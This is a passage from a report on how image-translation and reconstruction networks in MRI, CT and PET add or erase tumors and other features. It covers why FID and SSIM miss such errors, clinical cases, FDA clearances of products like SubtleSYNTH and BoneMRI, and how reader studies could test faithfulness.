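| CycleGAN | 39.9 | 89.8 | 22.7 |
| GcGAN | 41.7 | 61.9 | 22.4 |
| SRUNIT | 42.5 | 58.9 | 21.8 |
| StegoGAN | 36.3 | 58.5 | 4.2 |

Neither FID nor pixel error is a reliable guide to how often a model adds false tumors. SRUNIT, the method from Jia and colleagues' work on street scenes, has almost the same FID as StegoGAN but produced false tumors five times as often. CycleGAN has a much worse FID than SRUNIT but about the same false-tumor rate. StegoGAN's pixel error is only 9% below CycleGAN's, although its false-tumor rate is 81% lower.

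*Local Label-Informed Feature Transfer for Generating Ground-Truth Medical Images* (2026) points out that when a model changes only a small region of a healthy scan, the unchanged background dominates the FID. This partly explains why the FID can miss false features. *HalluGen* (2025) tested for the same problem in image restoration, which cleans up degraded images, by deliberately adding false features. The FID stayed close to that of ordinary restored images, while the overlap between true and apparent tissue types in the altered regions fell by half.

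FID can also fail on larger structures. Konz, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Perceptual Metrics for Medical Image Translation*, compared four unpaired methods for turning MRI scans of the lower spine into CT. The method with the best (lowest) FID, 208, had a Dice coefficient of only 0.138 when a program outlined the bones in its outputs. A method with an FID of 251 scored 0.942, though it also received the bone outlines as input. Konz and colleagues advise caution in using FID for medical translation and note that FID may be inaccurate for image collections as small as theirs.

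### When realism costs accuracy

Improving either realism or accuracy can also worsen the other. Yochai Blau and Tomer Michaeli are known for describing this as the perception–distortion tradeoff. Distortion is the average difference between the outputs and the true images. In *CHEM*, Li, Rosellon-Inclan and colleagues (2025) report that Blau and Michaeli define perceptual quality by how far the distribution of outputs diverges from that of real images.

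Suppose the T1 brightness at some point, given the FLAIR image, is equally likely to be 100 or 140. A translator that always outputs 120 has the lowest possible mean squared error, 400, but no real image has that value there. A translator that picks 100 or 140 at random produces a realistic mix of values, but it is wrong by 40 half the time, so its mean squared error is 800.

A translator whose outputs must always look realistic therefore has to guess when the source image doesn't determine the answer, and some of its guesses will be wrong. But the tradeoff between realism and accuracy doesn't make every hallucination unavoidable. If the FLAIR image clearly shows that a tumor is present, a T1 image can be both realistic and accurate. Realism in this tradeoff also means resembling real scans of the patients being translated. Adding tumors to match a target collection that has too many makes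 the outputs less accurate without making them more typical of those patients. Existing models also may not have reached the limit of the tradeoff. StegoGAN had both the lowest pixel error and the lowest FID in its comparison, so the extra false tumors its competitors produced weren't necessary for realism.

Kim and colleagues found that merging the separately generated regions of the industrial photographs late gave higher classification accuracy but a worse FID than merging them early. A developer who chose the merging point by FID would have made the images less faithful. Accuracy scores alone are not enough either. Li and colleagues found, on astronomical images and ordinary photographs, that models with similar accuracy can hallucinate to different degrees.

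### Lesion-level results from 2025 and 2026

Several recent papers test lesions directly, and some of the results are favorable. In *CycleGAN models show consistent brain MRI synthesis across datasets*, Shahrokhi, Oladosu and colleagues (2026) translated between T1 and T2 scans of people with multiple sclerosis, a disease that leaves scattered lesions in the brain. They ran a lesion-outlining program on the computed T1 images. The lesion-wise F1 score, which counts both missed and extra lesions and is 1 when there are none, was 0.698 for CycleGAN and 0.734 for Pix2Pix, a conditional GAN. The ratio of lesion counts in computed images to those in real images was 1.24 for CycleGAN and 0.76 for Pix2Pix, which suggests that CycleGAN added some lesions and Pix2Pix removed some. Volumes of the main brain tissues were mostly within about 1.5% of those from real scans.

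These results show that CycleGAN can be useful when the two image collections contain the same disease in the same proportion, as they did here because the T1 and T2 images came from the same patients. However, the test set had only 11 patients. The outlining program also received each patient's real FLAIR image, so it could have found a lesion that CycleGAN had erased from T1.

Diffusion models have also produced encouraging results. *VS-DDPM* (2026) replaced a missing MRI sequence with a computed one and found that the Dice coefficient for tumor outlines was only 4.5% lower than with a full set of real scans. As in the multiple sclerosis study, the computed scan was used alongside real ones, so the figure reflects the performance of the whole set and doesn't measure how faithful the computed scan is by itself.

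In other tests, translation damaged the details of tumors more than their overall extent. *SphereFlow* (2026) computed a contrast-enhanced T1 scan from three other sequences and gave all four to a tumor-outlining program. In its example, the program found the rough extent of the tumor when given scans from several earlier methods, but missed the core or broke it into fragments. The outlines from SphereFlow's own scan were closest to the truth. *WFM* (2026), which uses flow matching, often preserved tumors but left some of their cores short of detail. That detail depends on contrast agent leaking through a damaged blood–brain barrier, which scans without the agent do not record, so a better loss cannot recover it.

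Some recent remedies give the model the tumor's location. *GliomaINK* (2026) supplies its flow-matching model with outlines of the tumor and the surrounding anatomy along with the source scan. This should help keep a known tumor in place, but a person or program has to outline it first. *MPFlow* (2026) addresses a related task, reconstructing an MRI scan from incomplete measurements, and achieved a Dice coefficient for tumors of 0.743, compared with 0.618 for an earlier diffusion method. Reconstruction has an advantage over translation here because one can check the output against the scanner's measurements.

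The measures used in these papers still limit what they can show. *MOSAIC-Flow* (2026) reports lower pixel errors inside tumor regions than two competitors. These errors are more informative than a whole-brain average, but they do not show how many tumors were lost or invented. *Unified MRI Brain Image Translation via Hierarchical Tumor Structure Comparison* (2026) evaluates tumor regions separately, but only those larger than 32 by 32 pixels, so its regional scores leave out the smallest tumors. In *Mask-Guided and Fidelity-Constrained Deep Learning Model for Accurate Translation*, Khalil, Bajger and colleagues (2025) report a mean squared error of 197 for CT-to-MRI translation in stroke patients, compared with 435 for CycleGAN. They acknowledge that such overall scores may not reflect clinical value in detecting small lesions. They tested the model on five patients and did not evaluate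 lesion outlining.

Better test data are becoming available. *Contrast-X* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2026) provides scans with and without contrast agent from 2,642 patients, covering 11 organs, with every tumor outlined. Its benchmark includes radiologists' readings and an analysis of the lesions in the computed scans.

For paired translation, the problem has partly shifted from whether a tumor survives to how accurately the model renders it. But these results are weak evidence about what happens when tumors are more common in one set of training images than the other, because paired sets contain the same patients. Tests on BraTS also provide little evidence about whether models add tumors to images of healthy people, because all BraTS patients have tumors.

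Unpaired translation remains underdetermined with newer methods. Yoshai and Shaked (2026), in *PRISM*, call the task "fundamentally under-constrained" and use flow matching with a gate that controls how much each part of an image may change. The gate preserves features that are typical of the target collection and lets unusual ones change. If the target collection contained no tumors, the gate could let the model change a tumor. Yoshai and Shaked also let users protect chosen regions by hand or with a detector, and they add a check on the diagnosis for medical images. Their five benchmarks include tissue slides but no brain scans, so they do not show whether these safeguards would preserve a brain tumor.

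## The risk to patients and the evidence from clinical use

If a translator removes a tumor from an image, the patient may go untreated while the tumor grows. A patient whose translated image shows an added tumor may face further scans, a biopsy or even surgery on healthy tissue. During treatment, a tumor that looks smaller in the translated image than it is could make a failing drug seem to work.

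False tumors are a particular problem where real ones are rare. Suppose 10,000 people have brain scans and 100 of them have a tumor. A translator that preserves every real tumor but adds a false one to 4% of healthy brains would produce 396 false tumors, so about four in five of the apparent tumors would be false. At a cancer center where half of the patients have tumors, only about 4% of the apparent ones would be false. A low share of false tumors at the center would therefore be weak evidence that the same translator is safe to use where tumors are rarer.

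### Why a reader may not notice

Doctors already cope with flawed images, but they can usually see the flaws. *Hallucinations in medical devices* (Granstedt, Kc and colleagues, 2025) argues that errors from neural networks are more dangerous because they may fool even experts. The researchers work at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, but their paper is not official guidance.

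They define a hallucination as a plausible error. They call it impactful if it makes the device worse at its task, and benign if it has no significant effect. An obvious error does not count, however serious. The same error can fall into different categories depending on the user and the task. A false spot on a vertebra might be benign when a surgeon measures the curve of the spine, but impactful when an oncologist later checks the same image for cancer.

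On this view, a device can make fewer serious errors than its predecessor and still do more harm if doctors miss more of them. Suppose an older method makes ten serious errors in 1,000 scans and doctors catch nine, while a newer one makes four and doctors catch one. The newer method leaves three errors undetected instead of one. In an example from the paper, a network sharpened a low-resolution CT image and added two loops of bowel and some plaque-like deposits. These errors were evident only in comparison with the full-quality scan, which a doctor would not normally have.

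Granstedt and colleagues also stress that processing cannot recover information about a patient that the scan never recorded. The underlying result is the data processing inequality:

$$I(X;Z)\le I(X;Y).$$

Here $X$ is the patient's true condition, $Y$ is the scan, $Z$ is any image computed from that scan, and $I$ measures how much information one variable gives about another. A translated image contains no evidence about the patient beyond what is in the source scan. Anything else in the image comes from patterns in other people's scans. Processing can still help a reader by making recorded information easier to see.

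For this reason they advise against using generative models to compute CT from PET, a scan that shows where the body takes up a radioactive tracer. The physics of the two scans differs too much for the training data to determine a unique answer. They also warn that hallucinations "must be expected" when a patient has a disease absent from the training data, and cite the 2018 experiment as a demonstration. This can happen with rare diseases as well as new ones.

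They draw a parallel with language models, which developers train to produce likely outputs rather than accurate ones. Likely outputs are often accurate, but likelihood is a poor guide to accuracy in fields such as medicine, where rare events matter.

### Errors in real scans

Much of the clinical evidence comes from the related task of reconstruction. A scanner can take fewer measurements to save time, and a neural network then compensates for the missing ones.

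The 2020 fastMRI challenge tested methods for reconstructing brain scans from a quarter or an eighth of the usual measurements. Muckley, Riemenschneider and colleagues (2020) report in *Results of the 2020 fastMRI Challenge for Machine Learning MR Image Reconstruction* that six radiologists compared the best entries with the full scans and ranked them by how well they showed disease. Some networks added a false blood vessel or a false groove in the brain's surface, and others turned an abnormality into a normal structure. Several radiologists said that none of the images made from an eighth of the measurements would be acceptable.

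The false features appeared in images with high structural similarity (SSIM), a score that compares local brightness, contrast and structure with the true image. SSIM was still a fair guide to overall quality, since the highest-scoring finalist also received the radiologists' best rating in 16 of 18 cases. *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* (Buğday, Saeys and Peck, 2026) also found that SSIM and two other common scores could not separate reliable reconstructions from hallucinated ones.

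The fastMRI finalists trained their networks to match each patient's true image, with SSIM or a similar measure as the loss and no discriminator. Plausible-looking errors can therefore arise without a distribution-matching loss. Replacing that loss would remove one cause of false features, but a hospital would still have to check for false features with other causes.

Deep Resolve Boost, commercial Siemens software that reconstructs MRI scans, has produced a similar error. *Deep Learning Reconstruction of Accelerated MRI* (Bosbach, Merdes and colleagues, 2024) describes a 30-year-old man with hip pain who had a conventional scan and a faster one in the same session. The faster scan, which the software reconstructed, took about two minutes instead of three. Its images showed cartilage peeling away from the bone, while the conventional images showed an intact joint. The false injury appeared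 in at least 11 consecutive images, so a radiologist could not have dismissed it as a flaw in a single slice.

This evidence comes from one patient, and the researchers treated the conventional scan as correct and did not report a surgical check. Another study compared accelerated knee scans with what surgeons found. Radiologists reading those scans detected 85% of cartilage defects and correctly ruled out a defect in 88% of cases without one, according to the radiology news site AuntMinnieEurope. These figures combine the software's errors with the readers' errors, so they do not measure how often the software added an injury that wasn't there.

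In *DREAM*, Xia, Bayerlein and colleagues (2025) collect examples of errors in translated images from nuclear medicine, the field that includes PET. In a PET image computed from an MRI scan, part of the brain appeared to take up more glucose than it really did. They warn that this could lead to a misdiagnosis of Alzheimer's disease. Alzheimer's usually lowers glucose uptake in that region, so the error would be more likely to hide the disease than to imitate it. They also note that a network may add lesions in places where the training data contained many of them, such as the liver. This resembles the effect of tumor share in the 2018 experiment.

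Their definition of hallucination is narrower than the FDA scientists'. It covers false additions, but they class an erased lesion as a general error. A developer who reported only hallucinations in this sense could leave out every erased tumor.

There appears to be no published case of a patient harmed by a false feature in a translated image. The closest event is a 2020 recall of Siemens software that computes CT images from MRI for radiotherapy. According to the FDA's record, the software might produce an image with the wrong geometry if a user changed the scan's orientation, and planners who did not notice could calculate the wrong radiation treatment. Nobody had reported such an incident, according to the recall text in AI Analytics' *FDA recall Z-2688-2020*.

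The lack of documented harm is only weak evidence of safety. Few hospitals rely on translated images, and someone must discover an error and trace it to the software before they can report it. If a translated image hides a patient's tumor and the tumor becomes visible a year later, a doctor may assume that it is new.

### Computed images for diagnosis

Hospitals have practical reasons to accept some risk. Patient movement is a common problem in MRI. *Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of AI-driven MRI Motion Artifact Detection and Correction* (Safari, Eidex and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that 15–20% of brain and nerve imaging exams need repeat scans, at a possible cost of over $300,000 per scanner each year. Shorter scans give patients less time to move. Radiology Business' *Deep learning slashes real-world MRI scan times* reports a study of 170 patients in which network-based reconstruction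 cut the average knee scan from nearly 10 minutes to about 5.5. A sequence computed from existing images takes no additional scanner time.

The FDA (2024) cleared one such product, SubtleSYNTH, in July 2024. It uses T1 and T2 scans of the spine to compute a STIR image, which suppresses the signal from fat so that swelling stands out. AuntMinnie's *Subtle Medical gets FDA clearance, launches MRI software suite* reports that the maker is extending the product to other parts of the body.

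The maker compared computed and real STIR images from 104 patients. In one study, at least four radiologists saw only the real or the computed STIR image. In another, they also saw the patient's other scans. Each reader saw the other version at least a month later, and classified every case by its main condition, such as infection, injury or normal. The maker's limit for the difference between real and computed images was 10%. The estimated difference was 2.12% with the STIR image alone (95% confidence interval −1.31% to 5.88%) and 0.63% with the other scans (−4.19% to 5.9%).

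This is much better evidence of faithfulness than a realism score, because readers judged both images of the same patient. Seeing the other scans should also help, since a doctor can question a lesion that appears only in the computed image, but the intervals overlap too much to show whether it did.

But agreement on the main condition doesn't rule out a lost lesion. If a patient has two tumors and the software erases one, the category may stay the same. Most categories also have only 12 cases, so an error that affected one in 20 patients with a given condition would have a 54% chance of not occurring in any of them.

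In *Deep Learning–Generated Synthetic MR Imaging STIR Spine Images*, Tanenbaum, Bash and colleagues also found computed images diagnostically equivalent to real ones, and rated the computed images higher for quality. That rating is not evidence that the computed images were more faithful.

In August 2026 the FDA cleared a new version of BoneMRI, made by the Dutch company MRIguidance (FDA, 2026). The software converts a dedicated MRI scan into CT-like images of the spine and pelvis, and can now also compute T1 images of the spine. Both BoneMRI and SubtleSYNTH depart from the 2018 advice against interpreting translated images directly. But BoneMRI's permitted use excludes diagnosing or monitoring tumors, the tasks for which false or missing tumors matter most. SubtleSYNTH's clearance contains no such exclusion.

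Three readers compared BoneMRI's computed T1 images with real ones in 59 patients. The differences for the main types of disease ranged from −1.1% to +0.6%, well inside a 10% limit. The separate image-quality tests were less demanding, requiring an average peak signal-to-noise ratio above 17.3 around the bones. A score of 17.3 corresponds to a typical error of about 14% of peak brightness. The public summaries for BoneMRI and SubtleSYNTH mention machine learning but not the training losses, so the results provide little evidence about the safety of CycleGAN or any other particular objective.

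### CT images for radiotherapy

A CT image computed from MRI has a narrower use. Doctors can locate the tumor on the real MRI scan and use the computed CT to calculate how much radiation each tissue absorbs. Using a computed CT also spares the patient the radiation of a CT scan. A false tumor made of soft tissue would barely change the calculated dose, because it would be treated as absorbing about as much radiation as its surroundings, but a false piece of bone or a shifted skull could change the dose considerably.

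The tests reflect this purpose. Innolitics' *MRCAT brain*, a summary of an FDA record, indicates that Philips obtained clearance for its brain product through technical tests, without a clinical trial. The product's network outlines the bone and the body, and the software assigns densities from the fat and water signals, which leaves less room for invented features than a GAN does. For the 2021 version of Siemens' software, Innolitics lists a limit of 1 mm for average geometric error. The density limits were 50 Hounsfield units in soft tissue and 200 in bone, on a scale where water is 0 and air is −1,000. Many tumors differ from nearby tissue by less than 50 units, so an image could lose a tumor and still pass this test. Such an image may be acceptable for calculating a dose, but it would be useless for finding the tumor.

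*Challenges and opportunities in the development and clinical implementation of artificial intelligence* (Villegas, Dal Bello and colleagues, 2024) reports that clinical use was still limited. Regulators had approved products for the pelvis, brain, and head and neck, but hospitals used only a handful of methods. There was no agreed standard for checking the images, so each hospital had devised its own. Villegas and colleagues advise against applying a model to patients outside the range of its training data. For example, a model trained on men without hip implants should not be used on a man who has one.

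Researchers still use CycleGAN for this task. In *Quantifying setup uncertainty between computed tomography guidance and magnetic resonance guidance*, Salzillo, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) trained a modified version on 14 patients and used it to simulate how physicists would have positioned five others with CT. They relied on earlier validation of the method, checked the computed images by eye, and did not use them to calculate dose. They describe computed CT as a research tool that is not in routine use for treatments on an MR-linac, a radiotherapy machine with a built-in MRI scanner. Joshua Palmer, a doctor at Ohio State University, said in Applied Radiation Oncology's *Synthetic CT* that an incorrect density could harm a patient, which was why the university was running a prospective trial with 30 participants.

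Computed images used only to train other programs carry the least direct risk to patients, and Cohen and colleagues accepted that use. Granstedt and colleagues warn that, in the longer term, outputs from AI devices could make medical databases unsuitable for training later models. Hospitals can reduce this risk by keeping computed images clearly labeled.

### What regulators require

To get FDA clearance for these products, the maker must show that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Clearance does not mean that the agency has found the product free of hallucinations. BoneMRI's maker compared it with its own previous version, and SubtleSYNTH's maker compared it with SyMRI, which computes several sequences from one specially designed scan. After clearance, manufacturers must maintain a quality system, label the product truthfully and report adverse events.

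BoneMRI's clearance also includes a change control plan, which lets the company retrain the model on more data without a new application if the updated version passes the existing tests. Adding data changes the make-up of the training set, and in the 2018 experiment such a change was enough to alter the apparent diagnosis. An error like that could fail to show up in average image scores, so repeating the reader study after retraining would be a better safeguard.

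The FDA finalized its guidance on such plans in December 2024 and issued draft guidance on AI device software in January 2025. In *Hallucination in Medical Imaging AI*, Alshahrani and Behzad (2026) interpret the two documents as requiring control of hallucinations throughout a product's life, including after it goes on sale.

### Checks that test faithfulness

A more informative reader study would count individual lesions. Xia and colleagues suggest that doctors mark the location of each false feature, describe it and rate its severity. They caution that experts may be misled without a real scan for comparison. To find erased lesions as well, readers would have to mark every lesion on the real scan and look for it in the computed one.

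Such a study should include healthy people as well as patients, since only their scans can show how often the software makes a healthy person look sick. It would also have to be larger than existing studies. Even a study that finds no errors needs about 300 cases to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%. Hospitals could add to this evidence by occasionally acquiring the real sequence too, which would test the software on their own scanners and mix of patients.

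Even a large study cannot cover a disease that appears after it ends. Software can instead flag scans that look unfamiliar, as the anomaly detector in Local Diffusion does for parts of an image. Xia and colleagues describe a related method that compares a network's internal features for a new image with stored features from reliable examples. The method needs no real scan of the patient, but its scores cannot be compared between networks. Xia and colleagues knew of no nuclear medicine data set with labeled hallucinations for training an automatic detector.

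These warnings are most useful for rare diseases, unusual anatomy and implants. They offer less protection against errors caused by mismatched tumor shares, because the source image may be an ordinary scan of a healthy brain and the added tumor may look like a typical real one.
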